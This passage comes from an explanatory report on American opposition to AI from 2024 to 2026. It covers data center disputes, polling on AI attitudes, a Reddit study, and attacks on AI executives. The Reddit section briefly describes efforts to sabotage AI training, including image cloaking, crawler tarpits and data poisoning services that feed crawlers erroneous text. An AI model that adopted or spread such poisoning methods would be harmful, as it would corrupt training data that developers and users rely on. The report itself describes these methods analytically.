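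Whether she is right depends on how much the new customer adds to the utility's costs and how much of that increase the customer pays. For example, a utility that spends $600 million a year on plants and wires and sells 10 million megawatt-hours has to charge $60 per megawatt-hour to cover those costs, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $600 a year toward them. In this example, a new data center uses 2 million megawatt-hours a year and pays the same rate as everyone else.

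If the utility has spare capacity and needs only $30 million a year of new equipment, it spreads $630 million over 12 million megawatt-hours, and the household's share falls to $525. If it has to build plants and lines costing $180 million a year, it spreads $780 million over the same sales, and the household pays $650. The household's bill stays the same if the data center adds $120 million a year in costs, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate. In the worst case, the utility builds everything, the data center never opens, and the household pays $780.

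The effect of growing electricity demand on prices has varied by region. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. Most utilities had spare capacity in those years. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, had much less. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year starting in June 2025, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that total to data centers. Households pay part of this cost even if a data center covers the full cost of its own connection.

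A 2024 study by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research agency, found that data centers were paying their full share of costs at the time, but projected that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. Utilities have also spent heavily on replacing old lines and protecting them from storms and fires, so residents who blame data centers for every recent increase are going too far. Their fear that data centers will lead to higher bills over the next ten years is more reasonable.

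Regulators can prevent much of the harm. In July 2025 Ohio ordered new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the example above, a contract requiring the data center to pay the full $180 million would leave the household's share at $600. After the Ohio rule took effect, pending requests for power at AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many developers had never been sure they would build.

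### Water, noise and land

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google's data centers used about 7.7 billion gallons worldwide in 2024. American golf courses use about that much in five days, so the national total is a poor reason to oppose data centers.

Data centers can seriously strain a town's limited water supply. In On Point's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*, a resident asks how a project could take 619 million gallons a year when officials were telling people not to water their lawns. That is roughly what 5,600 American households use in a year. JLARC found that most of Virginia's data centers used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more. The difference comes mainly from the cooling system. Closed-loop systems recirculate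 water and evaporate little of it, but they usually need more electricity. A developer who agrees to use less water may therefore make problems with electricity worse.

The same Utah resident feared that the project would cause heart disease and cancer. That fear goes beyond the evidence on data centers in general, although exhaust from the gas turbines and diesel generators that power some of them can aggravate heart and lung disease.

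Noise complaints are better founded than they may seem from the measurements alone. Cooling fans produce a low hum day and night, and turbines add to it. Local noise limits usually rely on a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so the hum can keep people awake and still be legal. JLARC concluded that buildings on this scale are largely incompatible with housing, yet about a third of Virginia's data centers stood near homes.

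The evidence about land is more limited. Mills reports that a lobbyist for Virginia's home builders told a hearing in January 2026 that data centers were outbidding housing developers across much of Northern Virginia. Home builders have an obvious interest in cheap land. Mills also reports that land prices in some Texas markets had risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. Higher prices benefit farmers who sell, but not neighbors who wanted to keep farming or buy a house.

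### Tax breaks and secrecy

Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which is expensive and has to be replaced every few years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a projection by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that the Texas exemption will cost about $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural residents saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". In Oregon, land-use advocates sued the city of Hillsboro in June 2026 over its incentives. Hillsboro has 21 data centers, finished or under construction, on about 470 acres.

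Such estimates overstate the loss if some of the companies would otherwise have built in another state. Local governments can also benefit from a project that costs the state money, because the state gives up sales tax while the county collects property tax. Data centers provided about 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, according to JLARC. But they create few permanent jobs. JLARC estimated that a typical building employs about 50 people once it is running, although its construction can employ 1,500.

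Secrecy makes all these complaints worse. Developers often ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before revealing who will use a site or how much water and power it needs. One reason is that landowners raise their prices when they hear that Amazon is buying. But officials who sign cannot answer voters' questions about the project, and voters may conclude that the answers are bad. Some states have restricted these agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

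### Project Blue in Tucson

A dispute in Arizona involved most of these complaints. In June 2025, Pima County supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell 290 acres southeast of Tucson to the developer Beale Infrastructure for a data center called Project Blue. County officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In July, residents learned from a local news outlet that the intended user was Amazon's cloud computing division.

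Beale wanted the city to annex the land so that Tucson's utility could supply water to the site. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline to bring in treated wastewater for cooling, but planned to use drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Supporters pointed to the tax revenue and construction jobs. Beale had difficulty winning support in a desert city that had spent decades persuading people to save water, and opponents filled the public meetings.

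On August 6 the city council unanimously refused to annex the site. The council in Chandler, near Phoenix, also unanimously rejected a data center. Newser's *Data Center Backlash Upends Local Politics Nationwide* links both decisions to anger over nondisclosure agreements.

Project Blue continued after the vote. Beale still had its agreement with the county, so it redesigned the data center to use air cooling instead of city water, and in December state regulators approved its contract for electricity. The vote protected Tucson's water supply, but the council had no power to stop a project outside the city limits. Residents who objected mainly to the electricity demand or to AI therefore gained very little.

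### How much opponents have stopped

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. It tracks projects, local groups, petitions and legislation, and sells the detailed versions of its reports. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states.

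Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, the latest it has reported on. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that these made up more than half of the large projects Data Center Watch had started tracking in that period. Data Center Watch also found 843 opposition groups, only ten more than in the first quarter. Hawaii was the only state without one.

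These figures are good evidence that opposition is widespread, but weaker evidence of how much construction it has prevented. A $10 billion project adds $10 billion to the total whether opponents block it or delay it for a few months. Data Center Watch's early report counted the two separately, with $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. A project may also have other problems, such as a power shortage or a developer who has run out of money, and an outsider cannot easily tell which problem caused a delay.

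Some of the projects might never have been built anyway. The research firm SemiAnalysis made this criticism of a different tracker, run by the firm Sightline, arguing that lists of publicly announced projects contain too many speculative proposals from inexperienced developers. Sightline's data had led to reports that half of the data centers planned for 2026 were facing cancellation or delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had only nine outright cancellations in its database in February.

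Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment halted that quarter at about $64 billion.

Meanwhile, the industry has kept building. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that 181 data centers were under construction in the continental United States in October and another 539 were in planning. SemiAnalysis told them that companies may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and that nearly half of it is already at an advanced stage of construction. But opposition has made some projects riskier. In New Mexico, Oracle acted to protect itself from the cost of delays to a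 $165 billion development, which faced permitting and power problems as well as local resistance.

### Moratoria

A moratorium temporarily halts new permits, usually to give officials time to write rules. Local governments passed 173 moratoria on data centers in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025, according to Bommarito's figures in Davis and Olson. By October there were more than 300.

Other counts are much lower. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities had found 76 local governments that tried to pass a moratorium or ban, but noted that the true number was probably higher. Small towns pass many of these measures, and a national organization can easily miss them.

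The growth in moratoria may help explain why Data Center Watch found fewer disputed projects in the second quarter, since a town with a moratorium does not have to fight individual projects. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, passed one although nobody had proposed a data center there, and Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply.

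A pause that long could be hard to defend. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* notes that cities are limited in how they can use moratoria and for how long, and that the limits vary by state. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but suggested that courts should be especially skeptical of moratoria longer than a year. A town that uses the time to study water and noise and then writes rules is in a stronger position than one that keeps renewing the pause. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues similarly, on policy grounds, that a pause leaves officials no better informed unless they use it to gather information.

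*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in nine Ohio communities approved permanent bans in the November midterms, either on all data centers or on those using more than 25 megawatts. Of the places that voted, only Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a restriction, which would have required extra reviews for industrial projects.

States have been more cautious. Legislators proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a ban, according to Data Center Watch. In July, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide pause. The order stops environmental permits for up to a year for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Tech Policy Press' *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. SemiAnalysis estimates that it has delayed nearly one gigawatt, about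 2% of what the industry may add nationwide in 2027. In Texas, a much larger market, Republican Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that has added months to the wait for a grid connection.

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, while few governors wanted to follow Hochul. Governors have reason to hesitate, because a state that refuses data centers loses the investment to its neighbors. County officials see angry residents in person and may lose their seats over a single project.

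### What companies offered

Developers used to offer towns mainly jobs and tax revenue. As they lost more votes, they began making promises that addressed opponents' complaints. In January 2026, Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, stop asking for local property tax breaks, and return more water to local supplies than it took. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers need.

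The pledge would address McAvoy's complaint if the companies kept it, but it is voluntary. State regulators decide how utilities divide their costs among customers, so a rule like Ohio's protects residents better than a company's promise. The pledge also does not cover the higher auction prices that households in PJM's territory pay when demand exceeds supply.

Some companies have offered to build their own power plants instead of relying on the grid. This may spare other customers the expense of building them, but most such plants burn natural gas, and their turbines give neighbors another reason to object. Some people oppose data centers because they do not want more powerful AI, and no payment or design change will satisfy them.

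### Threats against officials and arrests at meetings

The officials who decide on data center proposals are much easier to reach than the head of an AI company. Many serve part time, and they live among the people who are angry with them. On April 1, 2026, the Metropolitan Development Commission in Indianapolis approved a $500 million data center by the developer Metrobloks in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighborhood northeast of downtown. Ron Gibson, who represents the area on the City-County Council, had spoken in favor of it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member’s home*.

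Five days later, shortly before 1 a.m., someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door while he and his 8-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* reported that the attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS" in a plastic bag. Gibson heard the bangs but didn't notice the bullet holes until hours later, when he came home from the gym.

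Indianapolis police called the shooting an isolated, targeted incident. Their violent crimes task force led the investigation with help from the FBI, according to Mirror Indy (2026). Police had made no arrests by that Thursday, Moneywise reported. The note was then the only public evidence of a motive. It makes a connection to the data center very likely, but it does not show whether the attacker lived nearby, belonged to a group or cared about AI.

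Protect Martindale Brightwood, the neighborhood group that had fought the project, condemned the shooting and said it would not "allow violence to define this movement". Gibson kept supporting the data center. The shooting was the first violence in the county's disputes over data centers, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

Threats are more common than attacks, though nobody seems to have counted them. The Miami Herald quoted one local official as saying, "I can't take it anymore. The threats." Her board had voted against rezoning farmland for a data center, but the dispute ended in a settlement and construction went ahead. Residents began trying to recall officials, which is lawful, even though the board had taken their side in the vote.

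In Imperial County, California, sheriff's deputies arrested a 22-year-old man for allegedly threatening a local developer in a Facebook group, and he faces a felony charge, according to *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats*. The Soufan Center, which studies political violence, has recorded a rise in online threats to sabotage data centers since early 2024.

Police have arrested far more people for their behavior at public meetings than for violence. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that *Futurism*, a technology news site, had counted at least 37 arrests of data center protesters in 2026, and that most of those arrested had acted peacefully. They included a farmer in Oklahoma who spoke a few seconds past the time limit and a teacher in Kansas whom officers dragged out of a meeting for clapping.

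A board needs some rules, because a crowd that shouts down speakers can stop a meeting and keep other residents from being heard. Removing someone for clapping goes well beyond that. Officials who have received threats may see danger in an ordinary angry crowd, and *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes arrests and reported threats growing together. But the farmer and the teacher were using the public hearing for its intended purpose, and such hearings are one of the few places where people can argue about AI in front of officials with the power to reject a data center.

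## What surveys and online discussion show, 2021 to 2026

Surveys are a better guide to public opinion than the people who attend a county hearing about a data center, sue an AI company or boo a commencement speaker, since those people are not typical of the public. But headlines about surveys often merge four attitudes: worry about AI, dislike of it, distrust of the companies that build it, and dislike of the men who run those companies. Someone can worry about AI and still enjoy ChatGPT, or distrust OpenAI without having heard of Sam Altman. Worry is the most common of these attitudes among Americans, and it was already widespread before most of the backlash began.

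### Worry since 2021

The most useful survey series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew has repeatedly asked American adults whether AI's growing role in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned in each year.

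| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The total has hardly changed since, even though the lawsuits over chatbot users' deaths, the super PACs and most of the fights over data centers came later. A rise in the number of worried Americans therefore doesn't explain the growth of the backlash. It more likely grew because people who were already worried found something specific to oppose. Some may also have become much more worried, which Pew's question would not detect.

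Overall concern stayed flat, but it rose by 16 points among adults under 30 between 2024 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 between 2023 and 2026.

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Quinnipiac University asked about each separately in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults that March. It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Only 38% were very concerned, which is a better estimate of how many people feel strongly.

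Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In late September 2026, 64% of 2,140 adults said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, while 8% said development was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In February, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults had found almost the same share, 63%, who thought it was too fast (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

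### Dislike of AI, and how wording changes it

People can think AI is moving too fast without disliking it. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March 2026, 46% had a negative view of AI and 26% had a positive one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings in the poll, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% of the same voters thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits, so at least one in ten thought this without having a negative view of AI.

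Dislike has also changed more over time than worry has. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of adults believed AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Quinnipiac, which has asked a similar question only twice, recorded a rise from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

The gap between Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% shows how wording affects results. Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac offered no such option, so anyone with mixed feelings had to pick a side or decline to answer.

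If both samples held the same opinions, the 52% in Gallup's middle group would have split in Quinnipiac's poll into 16 points for "more harm", 25 points for "more good" and 11 points for no answer. Removing the middle option would have produced a majority against AI, but also raised the share in favor from 9% to 34%. The comparison is inexact because Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives and Gallup asked about AI's effects in general. Still, a journalist could use either poll to make the public sound more hostile, by quoting Quinnipiac's 55% for "more harm" or Gallup's 9% for "more good".

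### Distrust of the companies and their leaders

Distrust of AI companies is common but does not seem to have grown. In Pew's surveys, 59% of adults in both 2024 and 2026 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a Gallup survey about businesses in general, 27% trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

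People also distinguish between companies. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic placed 15th among the 100 most visible brands in the 2026 Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations. Few of the people who rated it probably knew it well, since only 6% of adults told Pew that they used Claude, while 44% said they used ChatGPT.

Most Americans have no strong opinion of the men who run the AI labs. In late April 2026, less than two weeks after the firebombing of Altman's home, the polling firm Verasight asked 2,000 adults about several technology executives. It found that 28% viewed Altman unfavorably and 18% favorably, while 24% were neutral and 31% were not familiar with him (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026). Half were not familiar with Dario Amodei, and the rest were about evenly divided (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026).

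A poll that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published the previous June put Altman's unfavorable rating at 50%. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its question offered "not sure" but no neutral answer. Altman may have been just as unpopular in 2026, but more likely, many people who would have chosen a neutral answer picked "somewhat unfavorable".

TechSpot reported on a CNBC poll of people aged 18 to 34 in which at least 65% distrusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Those two figures add up to 100%, so the reported results have no category for people who had never heard of Nadella.

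Musk is the exception, because nearly everyone knows who he is. In April 2026, 47% viewed him unfavorably and 34% favorably, according to Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). But his ratings are a poor measure of attitudes toward AI, because they divide by party. Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that most Republicans liked him and most Democrats did not, whereas majorities in both parties disliked Mark Zuckerberg. Despite the campaign against Tesla, Musk's unfavorable rating among registered voters rose only from 44% in November 2024 to 48% in June 2026, according to surveys by Napolitan News Service (2026).

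### Age and party

Young adults use AI more than older people do. Until recently they were less worried about it, but they are now at least as negative on most measures. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41% in one year. In the Pew survey of February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

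Concern about jobs is an obvious reason. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2008) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. But young people also objected to uses that do not threaten their careers. Among them, 69% opposed letting the military use AI to choose targets and 24% supported it, compared with 51% and 36% of the public as a whole.

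Party differences are newer and less stable. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were mainly concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the parties were nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Since then Democrats have become the more critical party on several questions. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In late May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had said so in a YouGov poll (2026).

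Some of this is probably a reaction to who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Distrust of the companies rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans, which is why the national figure stayed at 59%. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

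Neither party has gained much from the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Other countries

Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea.

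Much of Asia is favorable toward AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand expected products that use AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because Ipsos polls online and its respondents in countries such as China and Indonesia are more urban, educated and connected than the population as a whole. But this sampling probably doesn't account for all of the difference. One plausible explanation for the rest is that many Americans associate new technology with Facebook, while many people in those Asian countries have seen it arrive together with rapidly rising incomes.

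People who view AI favorably may still oppose some of what its developers build. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that Thailand has temporarily halted data center construction, and also mentions protests against AI in India, Britain and France.

### Why use rises while opinion falls

In February 2026, 49% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the question slightly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of people who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. A company could reasonably take these figures as evidence that people like its products.

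In the Pew survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Only 49% used chatbots, so about six in ten users found them helpful in this way. But when Pew asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. People judge chatbots by their own experience and AI in general by its possible effects on everyone, so they can find chatbots useful and still expect AI to harm society.

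People also have little choice about some of their AI use. Sixty percent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, which most of them never requested. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for work, in some cases because a manager expects it. People can also use a chatbot without believing it. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most of the time.

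People who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely to be very concerned about it, as well as very excited, though companies sometimes hope that people will become friendlier as they learn more. Among those who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal, 12% were very excited and 50% were very concerned, compared with 3% and 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowledge may strengthen both feelings, or people with strong feelings may read more about AI.

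AI experts are far more hopeful than the public about how AI will affect work. The New Republic, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported that 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected good long-term effects on jobs. The figures match those from a 2024 Pew question, which asked about how people do their jobs rather than how many jobs there will be. Experts know more about the technology, but many also earn a living from it.

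### Which concerns matter most

No major poll seems to have asked people to choose among concerns about jobs, corporate power, harmful products, the environment and extinction. The AP-NORC poll comes closest. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Most also gave high priority to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth. About half gave high priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which the industry often cites as a reason not to regulate AI.

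People could call every one of those goals important, but a Politico poll asked respondents for their single biggest concern. Higher electricity costs were chosen by 29%, blackouts by 24% and job losses by 21%, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. The poll also asked about data centers, which may have made people think of their electricity bills. Support for a local data center was 37%, but it fell to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to the respondent's bill and to 12% if it would add $50. Quinnipiac found much more opposition, with 65% against a data center in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water and 41% noise.

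Job losses are the most widely expected harm. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But in Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though that was up from 21% a year earlier. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect fewer jobs, at 71% and 73%, even though office work is generally more exposed to AI.

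Concern about corporate power is also common, but pollsters have measured it less directly. In early 2025, 52% of Americans said the influence of Musk and other technology executives in the Trump administration was bad, and 36% said it was good, according to Navigator Research's *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative*. Those answers reflect opinions of Trump as well as of the executives. On harm from products, 71% told Pew that AI would make their personal information less secure. Pollsters have asked much less about the injuries behind the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI.

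Concern about extinction is the hardest to gauge. People who want AI kept under human control may fear a machine takeover, or may only want a human to review an insurance claim. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* mentions a survey in which most voters expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to be mostly harmful, so fear of very powerful AI is not limited to a few activists. But voters can tell a pollster that superintelligence would be harmful and not think about it again that year, whereas they have to pay an electricity bill every month.

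### Whom people attack on Reddit

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what people write about AI unprompted, rather than how they answer polls. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from 25 communities on the discussion site Reddit, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four defend it, two host arguments between the sides, and four discuss AI in general. After removing deleted and very short posts, the researchers used a language model to label each remaining post as toxic or not. A post counted as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, so firm but polite criticism of OpenAI did not count.

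A model classified 30% of posts as toxic in the communities devoted to the conflict over AI, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in communities that defend AI and 29.1% in those that oppose it, but this difference was not statistically significant. On 766 posts that people had also labeled, the model missed about a fifth of the toxic ones, and about a quarter of those it flagged were not toxic. These errors are too small to explain the nearly sevenfold difference between the conflict-focused and general communities.

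Less than half of the abuse was about companies or executives. In the communities that oppose AI, 46.5% of toxic posts attacked people who use or defend it, such as users who post AI-generated pictures. In the communities that defend AI, 67.2% attacked its opponents. The general communities were the only ones where most toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. In the communities devoted to the conflict, the number of posts has grown enormously since 2024, but the proportion that are toxic has been stable. When OpenAI released a popular image generator in March 2025, posts more than doubled but the toxic share hardly changed.

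Zhang and colleagues also identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI. In the communities devoted to the conflict, over half of these concerned keeping AI companies from collecting or learning from people's work. The most common method was image cloaking, in which an artist changes a picture in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a model trained on it. A few posts discussed crawler tarpits, which trap the programs that collect training data in an endless maze of generated pages. Data poisoning made up 4.6% of all the actions, mostly through services that feed crawlers text or code with deliberate errors. Tiny amounts of this material have reached a large public archive that developers use for training, but this is not evidence that it has damaged a model.

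Users who posted about these actions were less likely than others in the same community to write toxic posts. The study provides little evidence about threats or physical sabotage, however, because the researchers found actions mainly by searching for the names of known tools and missed most actions described without naming one.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that much of this anger has no clear target. "AI" can mean a chatbot, a surveillance camera, a data center or a machine that does not exist yet, and protesters' posters reflect this range, from killer robots to statistics about water. Luccioni and LaCroix compare the result to a moral panic, in which public outrage about a scapegoat far exceeds the harm the scapegoat does. In most moral panics, the authorities spread alarm about a marginal group, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies' own leaders spread this alarm because a product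 that might end civilization sounds valuable. They also argue that protesters who attack AI as if it were a single being make it seem more powerful and draw attention away from the people who decide how to build and use it.

The word "AI" is vague, so a poll question about it may make one person think of ChatGPT and another of a robot. But the public does distinguish between uses of AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% expected more good than harm, while respondents were almost evenly divided about health care. Some people object to specific things, such as higher electricity bills or a chatbot that discussed suicide methods with a teenager, and "panic" is the wrong word for those objections. Some of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI had no AI product to sell.

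### Whether a loud minority exaggerates the backlash

Defenders of AI companies often argue that a small number of very active people make the public seem angrier than it is, and they can cite the Reddit study as evidence. Communities devoted to the conflict accounted for 19% of the posts that Zhang and colleagues classified but 62% of the toxic ones. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week without joining any of those communities, and even 843 local groups opposed to data centers can include only a small part of the population.

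Polls with representative samples show that worry about AI extends beyond small groups of activists. In one random sample, 64% said that AI is developing too fast. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the researcher Alex Hanna as saying that most people angry at AI are "regular consumers" whom companies promised something better. Gallup's figures for Generation Z fit that description, since more than half use AI regularly and about a third say it makes them angry.

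The defense is stronger on the intensity of the hostility. About four in ten Americans are very concerned, fewer than half have a negative view of AI, and fewer than three in ten dislike Altman. Comments like those cheering the attack on his home come from people who chose to write them, and nobody knows how many readers silently disagreed. The people who express intense hostility are therefore a minority, but most Americans agree with them about the pace of AI.

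### Support for violence

Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether violence against AI executives in general is justified. The closest result is about Musk. In a Network Contagion Research Institute survey of more than 1,200 adults, published in April 2025, 31% said murdering him would be at least somewhat justified, and 38% said the same about Trump, according to Fox News. Among left-leaning respondents, the figures were 48% for Musk and 55% for Trump. The institute's researchers concluded in City Journal that an "assassination culture" had moved into the mainstream.

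Other surveys found much less support, even for far milder acts. PRRI (2026), which studies religion and politics, reported that 7% of Americans would justify damaging property as protest and 6% would justify pushing or punching a political opponent. In Verasight's *Views on political violence* (2026), 86% of 504 adults said assaulting someone for a cause they agreed with was unacceptable, and about 7% said it was acceptable.

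The lower figures are more credible as estimates of general support for violence, since almost a third of the country is unlikely to excuse murdering Musk if so few would excuse a punch. The institute's sample was not random, which can inflate extreme answers. The institute also asked about one widely disliked man at the height of his government role, and "at least somewhat" counts mild agreement together with strong. Some people may have used the question to express how much they hated him. Even the lower figures may include people who misread the question, but they could also understate sympathy for an attack on a particular executive, as the polls after Brian Thompson's murder suggest.

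Young adults are more accepting of political violence than older people. In a 2025 Gallup survey of over 20,000 adults, age was the strongest predictor of agreeing that violence is sometimes acceptable to achieve a political goal. Heavy social media users were also more likely to agree. Baptist News Global cites a Harvard poll in which nearly 40% of adults under 30 said political violence might be acceptable under certain circumstances, which could include resisting a dictator. Opinion of AI has also worsened most among young adults, but these surveys cannot show whether the same young people hold both views.

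## Attacks and threats against AI leaders, staff and laboratories, 2024 to 2026

Far fewer people have attacked an AI company than have told pollsters that political violence may be acceptable. Incidents since 2024 range from sit-ins to an alleged attempt to murder Sam Altman, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

In the table, "proved" means a court has convicted someone or nobody disputes the facts. "Charged" means prosecutors have accused a named person, who may be innocent. "Alleged" means a company, a witness or the police have given an account that no court has tested. "Unexplained" means something happened but nobody has established who did it or why.

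| Date | Incident | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Crowd burns a driverless taxi in San Francisco | Damage proved, motive unexplained |
| 2024–2025 | Stop AI members block the doors of OpenAI's offices | Proved |
| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its offices over a feared attack | Threat alleged, no attack |
| January 2026 | Arsonists cut power to part of Berlin | Damage proved, motive claimed in an anonymous letter |
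| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home, attempted break-in at OpenAI | Charged |
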